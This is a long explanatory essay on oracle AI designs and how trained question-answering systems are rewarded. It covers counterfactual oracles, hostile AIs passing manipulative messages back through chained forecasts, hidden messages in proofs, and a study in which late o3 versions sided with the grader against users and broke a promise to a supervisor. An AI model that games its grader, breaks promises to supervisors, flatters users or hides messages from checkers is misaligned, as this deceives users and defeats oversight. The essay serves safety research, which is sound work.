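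Wei Dai's winning low-bandwidth question was where to find evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned. The oracle would answer with a location and a type of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. If the police found enough evidence there, they would search more thoroughly, and the oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime was. He described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state". The world's land surface contains about 1.5 trillion squares ten metres across, so nobody could check every possible answer for danger in advance, although a pair of coordinates carries little information.

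Another of his entries meets the 2012 criteria better. The oracle names a place in computer code and a type of bug, experts look for the bug there, and the reward depends on how serious it is. The answer is specific and checkable, and programmers can undo a bad repair. Wei Dai noted that attackers could use the same answers to break into systems.

### Asking for work that people would have done

Wei Dai's best-known entry asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that will appear over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. If no one reads the answer, the site's readers vote on real posts as usual. When the period ends, a machine-learning model compares the most popular posts with the oracle's predictions, and the oracle's reward depends on how similar they are. If people read the answer, they get the research early.

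Wei Dai thought this was safe because the posts would resemble what researchers would have written anyway. He was less sure of the comparison model, because the oracle might learn to produce text that the model wrongly rated as similar. In that case, he suggested using a simpler measure. But any measure of similarity may reward hedging. If the best post will contain one of two very different proofs, the highest-scoring prediction might be a text that resembles both but is not a valid proof.

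The user cousin_it proposed a way to question an oracle without deciding in advance what information to request. On Monday, the asker promises that if no one reads the oracle's answer, they will spend the week watching the news and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle has to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

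cousin_it also mentioned lottery numbers, which are a riskier choice. The message describes a week in which nobody read the oracle's answer. An earthquake will probably happen in either case, but a small disturbance in the air could change which balls come out of a lottery machine. The prediction could be exactly right about the unread week and useless to the person who buys a ticket.

A third entry, also by Wei Dai, turns the oracle into something that acts. It works as follows:

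1. The operators ask what a committee of people would recommend doing next.
2. The predicted recommendation may be to ask another question, such as what would happen if the next action were X. The operators put this question to the oracle for several different actions.
3. If one of these answers goes unread, people really do X, and the committee scores the consequences.
4. The operators then ask what the committee would recommend if it knew all the predicted consequences. If that answer goes unread, the real committee reads the earlier predictions and decides.
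5. The system carries out the recommendation.

The system can work much faster than a committee because real people rarely have to meet. However, whenever a prediction about an action goes unread, somebody has to carry out that action. If one answer in a hundred goes unread and the system considers 1,000 actions, people must take about ten of them, including some that the committee would have rejected. Nobody could safely ask what would happen if a country launched its missiles, because the country would have to launch them if the answer went unread.

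Giammona asked for a proof of an important theorem that a proof checker can read, a request that doesn't depend on people at all. If no one reads the answer, the checker examines it, and the oracle receives a penalty of 1 for an invalid proof and 0 for a valid one. Giammona warned that people might not understand the proof and that the oracle might exploit a bug in the checker. Using several different checkers would reduce the second risk.

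As late as December 2025, Jason Rute wrote on Lean Zulip that Lean users had no clear notion of "correctness" for proofs from an adversary or an AI. The checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 did much to supply one.

A commenter on the contest pointed out that a valid proof can also contain a hidden message, because the oracle can add unnecessary steps. Even without such steps, ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, enough to encode nearly 22 bits. Another entrant suggested accepting only the shortest proof, and making the oracle prove to the checker that no shorter one exists. This would remove most of the oracle's freedom in how it writes the proof, but proving that a proof is the shortest may be much harder than proving the theorem.

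### Messages from a hostile future

A reader asked Wei Dai what would happen if another AI had written some of the future posts to manipulate people. The counterfactual design gives the oracle no reason of its own to manipulate anyone, but if it accurately predicts a manipulative post, its output will contain the same manipulative text. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum for a trusted research team instead, which helps only as long as no hostile AI can write there.

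cousin_it saw that the problem affected his own entry too. If a hostile AI takes over during the unread week, it can write the message at the end of that week. The oracle predicts the message correctly, people read it at the beginning of the week, and it may persuade them to build the same AI early.

It isn't obvious why the AI would write to the past. It exists in a world where nobody read the oracle's answer, and its message can only have an effect in a different world, where people did. Wei Dai compared this to *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment in which someone asks you for money after a coin lands tails and truthfully explains that, if it had landed heads, you would have received a large sum if and only if you are the sort of person who pays now. A hostile AI that would refuse to pay has no reason to send the message, and nobody knows whether a real one would refuse.

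A series of forecasts can carry a hostile AI's message further back in time if this would benefit the AI. In one hypothetical case, people ask for a seven-day forecast every five days, the AI would otherwise appear on day 30, and anyone who reads its message builds it within a day.

- The forecast made on day 25 predicts a message from day 32. The hostile AI writes that message, so people who read it on day 25 build the AI on day 26.
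- The forecast made on day 20 predicts a message from day 27. Even if nobody reads this forecast, people will probably read the one on day 25, so by day 27 the hostile AI is there to write the message.
- The forecasts made on days 15, 10 and 5 pass the message back in the same way.

The AI could then appear on day 6 instead of day 30. Armstrong had set aside $300 for good ideas that didn't win, and he gave the largest share, $150, to cousin_it for finding this "bucket chain".

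The chain can start only if there is already some chance of a hostile AI, and how much it adds to the risk depends on how the oracle answers. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of taking over within a month, and the oracle picks a possible future at random and reports the message from it. Each forecast then has a 1% chance of containing a hostile message. If people ask for a new forecast every day and the risks are independent, they have about a 26% chance of reading at least one hostile message within 30 days.

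An oracle that reports the single most likely message could report one written by a hostile AI, even if the AI had only a 1% chance of taking over. People would write the message in the other 99% of cases, but they could write billions of different messages, each of them very unlikely. The AI could make its text the most likely one by writing exactly the same text in every future it controlled.

Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. In one of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle chooses from a human-written list of actions, and judges later reward it based on the consequences. cousin_it argued that if one action would stop a hostile AI, the oracle might recommend a different one, because the hostile AI could take over the scoring and give the oracle the maximum reward.

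### A pause after an unread forecast

cousin_it at first concluded that counterfactual oracles with long answers should never be used. Wei Dai thought this was too categorical, because they might still be the best option available in some circumstances. In discussion with another commenter, cousin_it then arrived at a partial repair. Whenever an N-day forecast goes unread, people stop using oracles for the next N days.

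In the example, if the day-20 forecast goes unread, nobody asks for another before day 27. The message written on day 27 therefore comes from a world in which no warning or instruction arrived on day 25, which breaks the chain. As long as people read the forecasts, they can keep asking as often as they like. The pause also removes the temptation to repeat a question when its answer goes unread, since repeating it would spoil the score.

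Leaving some answers unread causes little disruption when forecasts are short. If one answer in a hundred goes unread and people ask for a seven-day forecast every day, they lose about one week in fifteen to pauses, and the commenters suggested insurance to compensate customers. But at the same rate, someone who asks for a one-year forecast every week has about a 41% chance of triggering a year-long pause within the first year.

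The rule doesn't stop a hostile AI that appears without help from a forecast. The day-25 forecast still predicts the AI's message from day 32, so the AI can reach people on day 25, though the pause keeps it from reaching back through more than one forecast.

Everyone with an oracle also has to obey the rule, including competing companies and governments that would profit from breaking it. A forecast is safe to read today only if people would later have kept to the pause had the forecast gone unread. The pressure to break the pause would be greatest during an emergency, when a hostile AI might be most likely to appear.

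Giammona's question has the advantage of needing only a short forecast, which gives a hostile AI less time to appear. A proof checker may finish within hours, and no person or AI has to write anything in the meantime. Another entrant tried to make long forecasts safer by limiting what people learn from them. The oracle would produce 100 possible messages, perhaps ten of them from hostile AIs, and people would see only a deliberately blurred answer to a question about the whole list, such as how many of the messages sound panicked. If changing one message can alter the probability of any answer by at most 1%, changing ten can alter it by only about 10%. Wei Dai objected that this would rule out most of the useful questions, including all of his own.

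### Predicting people instead of machines

The same problem returned when researchers began to think of language models as predictors of text. Someone might ask such a model for a research post from 2050, hoping to get decades of progress at once. Hubinger and colleagues warned that if a hostile AI is the most likely author of such a post, an accurate model might predict what that AI would write. This could happen even if nothing rewards the model for it and the AI doesn't care about other worlds.

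They doubted that the models of the time were predicting the future. One GPT-3.5 model often judged news articles fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it accepted the same articles with an earlier date. If asked for a post from 2050, such a model would probably write what someone today would write when pretending to be in 2050. Training on texts in order of date, or labelling each text with its true date and source, might produce real forecasts.

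Asking about the present avoids the AIs of 2050, but a hidden AI could still have written the text. Suppose there is one chance in a million that people will publish a complete solution to AI alignment this year, and one in 100,000 that a hidden hostile AI will publish something that looks like one. If a model has to assume that such a text exists, the AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it. The more impressive the requested text is, the less likely it is that a person wrote it.

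Hubinger and colleagues proposed asking for the most useful work that people would do in a world without AI systems that could write it for them, without favoring either the present or the future. This restriction excludes more and more useful work. Someone who had asked in 2025 for the best mathematics of November 2026, excluding everything written with AI, would not have received Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

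## What trained question-answering systems are rewarded for

Most people who ask a language model a question want an answer, not a prediction of what some author would write. Developers build a question-answering system in two stages. First, they train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After this stage, the model might follow "What is the capital of Peru?" with "Lima" or with four more geography questions, because exam papers contain lists of questions. Second, they score the answers the model produces and use the scores as rewards in further training.

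Some rewards come from people who rate or compare answers. Developers often train another model to imitate these ratings, since it can score far more answers than people could read. Other rewards come from automatic checks of whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, for example. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy to build.

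The reward acts as a second specification, in addition to the user's request. If a model was rewarded in training when its programs for sorting lists passed ten tests, it might have learned to write programs that store the answers to common tests instead of sorting. Such a program would earn the reward without doing what the user asked, and the user can't see what was rewarded.

### Why guessing pays

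Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used this idea to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The first stage explains part of this. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen someone's birthday can't work it out from other people's. Kalai and colleagues proved that any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. If no classifier could tell the true birthday from the 364 false ones, the model must give much of its probability to false ones. Roughly, its rate of false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate on a test where half the statements are true and half are false.

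The result implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many similar facts don't appear at all.

The theorem applies only to models that predict text well. It doesn't show that every possible system must hallucinate, because a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be terrible at predicting text. The earlier theory that the theorem extends defines facts oddly. According to *Innovation* (2026), it defines truth only by what the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating when it makes a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

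The second stage could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing can't lower the model's score, and on average raises it from 60 to 64. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

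They proposed to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) The model that guesses on all 40 questions now gets 4 right and 36 wrong on average, so its score falls from 60 to −44.

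The threshold has to be in the instructions because no single value suits everybody. A quiz player may want every guess, while a doctor may prefer no answer to one with a one in four chance of being wrong. A model given the threshold can serve both.

### What tests and training have done since

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of difficult factual questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 81% of the remaining questions (its "hallucination rate"), or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best overall score, because it declined much more often.

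For a while, models learned more facts without learning to decline. Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% on the same test but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that by November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% right. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions. These figures show that a model can know a great deal and still decline most of the questions it would get wrong. They don't measure a trend exactly, because they come from different companies' models and the test has changed since 2025.

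Kalai and colleagues had argued that specialised hallucination tests would achieve little as long as the main leaderboards rewarded guessing, and they repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. Leaderboards have since changed somewhat. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a newer version of the omniscience test as one of nine tests in the company's main index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the headline score of a separate index for models that make decisions. A right answer now scores above 50 and a wrong one below 50, with the exact score depending on the model's stated confidence.

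Wrong answers still reach people who rely on them. Voss cites a public tracker that, by June 2026, had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The rise presumably reflects more lawyers using AI, so it is weak evidence about error rates.

A better test changes a model only if developers also train the model for what the test measures. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reviews earlier methods that do this with a fixed penalty λ for errors. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and anyone who wants a different threshold has to train another model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), each question comes with its own threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15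 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale. The paper notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to follow the threshold but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right accurately.

A reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model to give an answer and state its confidence in it. When the reward depended only on how well the confidence matched the result, accuracy fell from 31% to under 1%. Under that rule, a model can earn nearly the full reward by giving a wrong answer and reporting almost no confidence in it. When the reward depended only on correctness, accuracy rose to 44%, but stated confidence was off by an average of 46 percentage points, nearly all of it overconfidence.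 The best combination of the two rewards reached 72% accuracy and reduced the average confidence error to 6 points.

The quadratic rule used in that experiment is a proper scoring rule. It failed because the model chose the statements to which it assigned confidence, and could make its answers easier to forecast by making them wrong.

Instructions alone can help too. *I-CALM* (2026) describes prompts that state a reward for abstaining and encourage honesty about uncertainty. With these prompts, GPT-5 mini more often withheld low-confidence answers, many of which were wrong.

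### Truth and what the judge believes

All these rewards assume that somebody knows the right answer. The problem changes when the model has information that its judges lack.

The predictor of camera footage is an example. Its forecast doesn't reveal whether a thief has used a picture to hide the theft of the diamond, but to forecast the footage well, the model may have to represent the thief and the picture in its calculations. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such a model to report the information it has about events off camera.

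The obvious method is to collect cases in which people know what happened, ask "Is the diamond still there?", and reward right answers. Two quite different policies would do well:

- Report whether the diamond is there.
- Report whether a person who watched the footage would believe that it is there.

If the trainers label 1,000 cases without a mistake, both policies score 1,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training gives the model no reason to prefer the truth in this situation. If the picture misleads the trainers and they mislabel ten cases, the truthful policy scores only 990, and training favours the other one.

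Adding harder cases helps only while people can still find out the correct answers. The policies give different answers to questions that nobody can check, which are the questions people would most want an oracle to answer.

ARC, the research organisation that published the report, called this an open problem central to AI alignment and invited proposals in a 2022 contest. ARC tests a proposal by trying to imagine a situation in which the training would produce the second policy anyway. According to Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, no proposal has passed this test. The standard is severe because one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method that might work on most real systems.

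When users judge the answers, a system can be rewarded for flattering them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model praised and agreed with users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that its changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured flattery later that year by asking 11 AI models about things users said they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even in some cases that involved deception. Participants in their experiments also rated flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, so training on such ratings would tend to increase flattery unless something counteracted it. The models they tested are now more than a year old, so the figures don't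 show how much the models of late 2026 flatter.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

In training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. A good grader usually rewards helping the user, so a model that tries to satisfy the grader is hard to tell from one that tries to help the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader.

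One test used thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts about how programmers should mark text in Python code, where single and double quotation marks work equally well. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double, and another copy was trained on the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used single quotes more often than the second, the belief about the grader had more influence than the belief about users.

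The researchers kept these preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a test and chosen whatever it thought the researchers hoped to see. They also had to teach the model that the grader and the user wanted different things, because a model taught only one party's preference often inferred that the other parties shared it.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less across versions.

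A second experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

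In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. Before training on any documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, while documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. The late version may already have expected rewards for finishing tasks. A similar gap appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify official reports.

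The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product people used. On two of the four main programming tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader. They suspected its training hadn't fully worked.

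How much a grader's preference affects a model's behaviour also depends on what the model has learned to do for reward. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, switching the documents moved behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points without that training and 15 points with it.

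The experiments tested programming, not factual question answering. If a question-answering system had the same tendency, its honesty would depend on whether it expected somebody to reward honesty. A good record on questions with known answers would then be poor evidence of its honesty on other questions, a difficulty Christiano, Cotra and Xu described.

### What a vague question means

Training on text and ratings also lets these systems give the kind of answer the asker wants, which no formal oracle can do. A language model asked who will win an election gives a name or a probability, not a list of the positions of atoms, even though nobody defined which features of the world matter to someone asking about elections. It learns this from training text, which contains many questions with answers that satisfied the people who asked them, and from raters, who mark down answers that miss the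 point.

This works even in specialised fields. One problem in *TheoPhysEval*, a test by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), is to find the "Page time" of a certain kind of black hole, and it is stated in a few deliberately terse lines. To understand it, a physicist would probably have to find a paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions, then work out how its equations change in four. A formal oracle would need to be given the equations, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the right number from the terse version.

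But a model can infer only what people usually mean. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. The error can't be detected from the question alone. Asking the user is the natural remedy, but the usual scoring gives no credit for a request for clarification, just as it gives none for "I don't know". If 70% of people who ask about phones mean mobiles, a model that guesses scores 0.7 on average and one that asks scores 0, although most users would happily take five seconds to reply.

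Philippe Laban and colleagues found signs of this in 2025. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns of a conversation, as a user who hadn't thought everything through might. The 15 models they tested performed 39% worse on average than when given the whole instruction at once. Models often made assumptions early, attempted a full answer and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. Newer models may handle such conversations better.

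Inferring meaning from ordinary language also lets irrelevant details affect the answer. Artificial Analysis tests for this in one part of its decision index. It asks a model 120 questions in several equivalent forms, such as by reordering the options or negating a yes-or-no question, and measures whether the model's probabilities stay the same. A formal oracle would pass automatically, because equivalent statements are either all true or all false.

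### Exact problems and open-ended research

The full TheoPhysEval collection shows how well these systems now answer precise questions. It contains 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. Without AI, a world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of about $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. Each system attempted the collection only once with web access, and some of the experts had used AI to prepare their solutions, so small score differences mean little.

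Chandra and colleagues at first counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions and concluded that Astra's answers were right. On a test, such errors lower a model's score by a few points until somebody finds them. If the same solutions had been used to assign rewards in training, the model would have learned to repeat the experts' mistakes.

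The problem that no system solved was the reverse of the others. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the intended solution involved some play on the question's wording. The person who set the problem knew what had generated the curve, and the model had to guess what that person had in mind.

Chandra and colleagues describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results by known methods. They think physicists still have to choose the questions. In their experience, AI agents propose new problems full of details that people find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, the agents are poor at replacing it with an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues admit they can't quantify these impressions.

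Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agent's two write-ups and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it tested its ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of the money unspent.

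The agent also asked AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. Over dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI systems were better at finding faults than at repairing them, which is mildly encouraging for Stephens-Davidowitz's proposal to ask an oracle for objections to its own plans.

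Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Both models are older than the ones that did best on TheoPhysEval, so the contrast between the two studies partly reflects a few months of progress.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites these rejections as evidence of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. The rejections support the claim that there is a gap. Showing that it is growing would require measuring performance on both kinds of task repeatedly, and open-ended work takes a lot of effort to grade.

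The evaluation organisation METR has begun to include such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not how fast they are improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models could be improving quickly at open-ended tasks while the gap still widens because they are improving even faster at checkable ones.

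## Whether a system can be useful and only answer questions

The leading question-answering systems of 2026 do more than answer questions. GPT-6 Astra could search the web while it worked on the TheoPhysEval problems, and the research agent that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested wrote code and ran its own experiments. An Oracle AI would leave such work to people. Since at least 2008, people have argued about how much less useful this would make it, and whether a machine could answer well enough to be worth asking without also pursuing goals.

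### A tool that shows its plan

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for systems that don't act. He was reviewing the organisation that later became MIRI, which hoped to design an AI whose goals would be safe to act on. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people found no mistake in the argument for its design, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it.

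Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought that writers on Oracle AI had overlooked this kind of system because they imagined an agent locked in a box.

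*Tools versus agents* tests the distinction on a request to prevent human suffering. The AI might offer two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Anyone can reject the first plan at a glance, but it would be much harder to notice a fatal step on page 900 of a plan.

Some people objected that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could treat its data as fixed and explain which further data would help and why. People could then collect the data themselves. If their reviews of one kind of request never found a problem, they could let the tool make those requests on its own.

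In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) proposed working on *domain-specific oracles*, which answer only one kind of question, often as components of larger systems. Their main example was computer algebra software, which solves equations and calculates integrals. They wanted to connect it to theorem provers, which could check its results.

Sarma and Hay warned that a larger AI might exploit faults in such a component, even if the component seems harmless. For example, a program might simplify √(x²) to x, which is wrong when x is negative, such as −3. A person might never notice the mistake, but an AI trying to justify a false conclusion could use it in its calculation. Running the calculation through a proof checker would catch the mistake.

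The proof of the Riemann hypothesis divided the work between Claude and the proof checkers in a similar way. But this arrangement needs a separate way to check each kind of answer, and nobody has a checker for fusion plants. Somebody also still has to combine the answers of a physics oracle and an economics oracle into a plan.

### Why good answers may require goals

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that answering a question is less passive than it looks. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they once had to learn to turn their head, and they had to buy the watch. A superintelligent oracle would similarly have to decide what information to gather, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. Those decisions have to serve some goal, and Yudkowsky expected any process that pursues a goal so powerfully to have effects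 its designers didn't foresee.

He also asked who would manage the consequences of the answers. An AI that shared people's values and acted on them would weigh the results of its actions. People who question an oracle may not foresee the results of following its advice, and the oracle may have no reason to warn them. To warn them about the loss of anything they value, it must know what they value, which is the difficult problem the oracle was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky wondered why an oracle that knew which questions people should ask would need people to ask them.

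Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky directly in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He listed four parts of the imagined tool that nobody had explained:

- how it understands what the user wants
- how it predicts the results of an action
- how it finds a good plan without examining every possible one
- how it explains the plan to the user

Planning is harder than the example of Google Maps suggests. Mathematicians and programmers spent about 30 years working out how to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, although anyone can check a solution by turning the cube. A machine that found better plans than people do would need to invent new methods.

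An oracle's answers may also be difficult to explain. If a chess program advises moving a pawn, its full reason may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky's other example was a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer, when no human can work out how the protein will fold. A laboratory could make the protein and examine it, so this answer is less mysterious than the example suggests, but people can't test a plan for the world economy in a laboratory.

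These arguments show that a powerful search has to happen somewhere, but not that the system has to prefer some states of the world to others. Language models are a partial counterexample, because they learn a great deal from training on text without anyone giving them a goal of answering questions. The search happens during training, when a program adjusts billions of numbers to improve predictions. The counterexample is only partial because developers then train the models with rewards, and because the models aren't superintelligent oracles.

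### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen accepted that people could build tool AIs, but expected agent AIs to beat them on both economic value and intelligence.

The economic argument starts with the delay people cause. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People may also introduce mistakes. In chess contests where each team combined humans and computers, a skilled human used to improve the team's play by choosing among the computer's suggestions. Gwern wrote that from about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

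The argument about intelligence is that a system choosing its own data can learn much faster than one that receives whatever data somebody happens to have. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a material fails. Testing samples at random temperatures will take on the order of 1,000 tests. If each test can depend on the last, the engineer can start at 500 degrees and keep halving the range, which takes ten tests.

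Gwern found the same advantage at many levels. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to study and when to consult a database. He also offered a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it does not cover safety or the size of the advantage.

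Karnofsky's suggestion about data rebuts part of this argument. In the furnace example, a tool could name each temperature and the engineer could run the test. The ten tests would still be enough, because the advantage comes from choosing them. Relying on a person to run each test becomes impractical when a good answer takes thousands of small choices, each depending on the result of the last.

### How Scientist AI would work

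The most detailed recent proposal for a system that only answers questions is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divided agency into what actions a system can take, whether it has goals (as a chess program does and a pure predictor doesn't), and how intelligent it is. They argued that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their design restricts the first two but not intelligence.

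The design works in three steps:

1. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data. It gives more weight to a theory if the theory is short and if the data are likely under it.
2. An *inference machine*, which is a neural network, receives a question and returns the probability of an answer. It approximates the average of all the theories' predictions, counting each theory according to its weight.
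3. The world model generates imaginary cases from its theories, and the inference machine practises on them.

Suppose a system is considering two theories about a new drug. One takes three fewer bits to write down, so it starts with eight times the weight of the other. The trial results are twice as likely under the longer theory, which reduces the ratio to four to one, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter theory rules out liver damage and the longer one gives it a 50% chance, the right probability of liver damage is 10%. A system that kept only the more probable theory would report no risk.

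Both sides of the dispute cite AlphaGo, a program that became better at Go than any human. It first learned to predict human moves, then improved much further by playing against itself. Gwern took this as evidence that acting beats predicting. Bengio and colleagues emphasised that the extra games came from the rules of Go, which fit on a page of code. AlphaGo didn't need to try anything in the outside world, and a good theory of chemistry might supply practice problems in the same way. But simulated drug trials can't reveal a side effect that the theory leaves out, so people will still have to run real experiments, which the inference machine's probabilities can help them choose.

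### Training without a stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how training could avoid giving the system goals by accident. Ordinary language models may pick up goals from the people whose writing they learn to continue. The paper proposes labeling the training data to prevent this. If a newspaper reports that a drug is safe, the label records only that the newspaper wrote this. The system must then treat "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation of the report. A user can ask how probable it is that the drug is safe, instead of asking what a newspaper would say.

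Training must also not depend on what happens after people receive the system's predictions. Developers must not reward a version of the system for its effects on the world, or even select the version whose published forecasts were most accurate, since those forecasts might have been accurate because they influenced events. Developers can still add those events to a later system's training data as ordinary facts.

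If publishing an answer would affect the outcome it predicts, a separate program that people can inspect chooses which answer to publish. In the bank run example, a rule to choose the least harmful self-confirming forecast would select 10%. The trained system, called the Predictor in the paper, also estimates how much each answer would increase the chance of a harm the designers have named. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer. This works where silence is safe, but according to the paper, cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

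The designers still have to define harm. The paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. But it argues that the definition needn't be perfect, because only the final check uses it and because the Predictor can consider several readings of a description in ordinary language.

### What LawZero has proved

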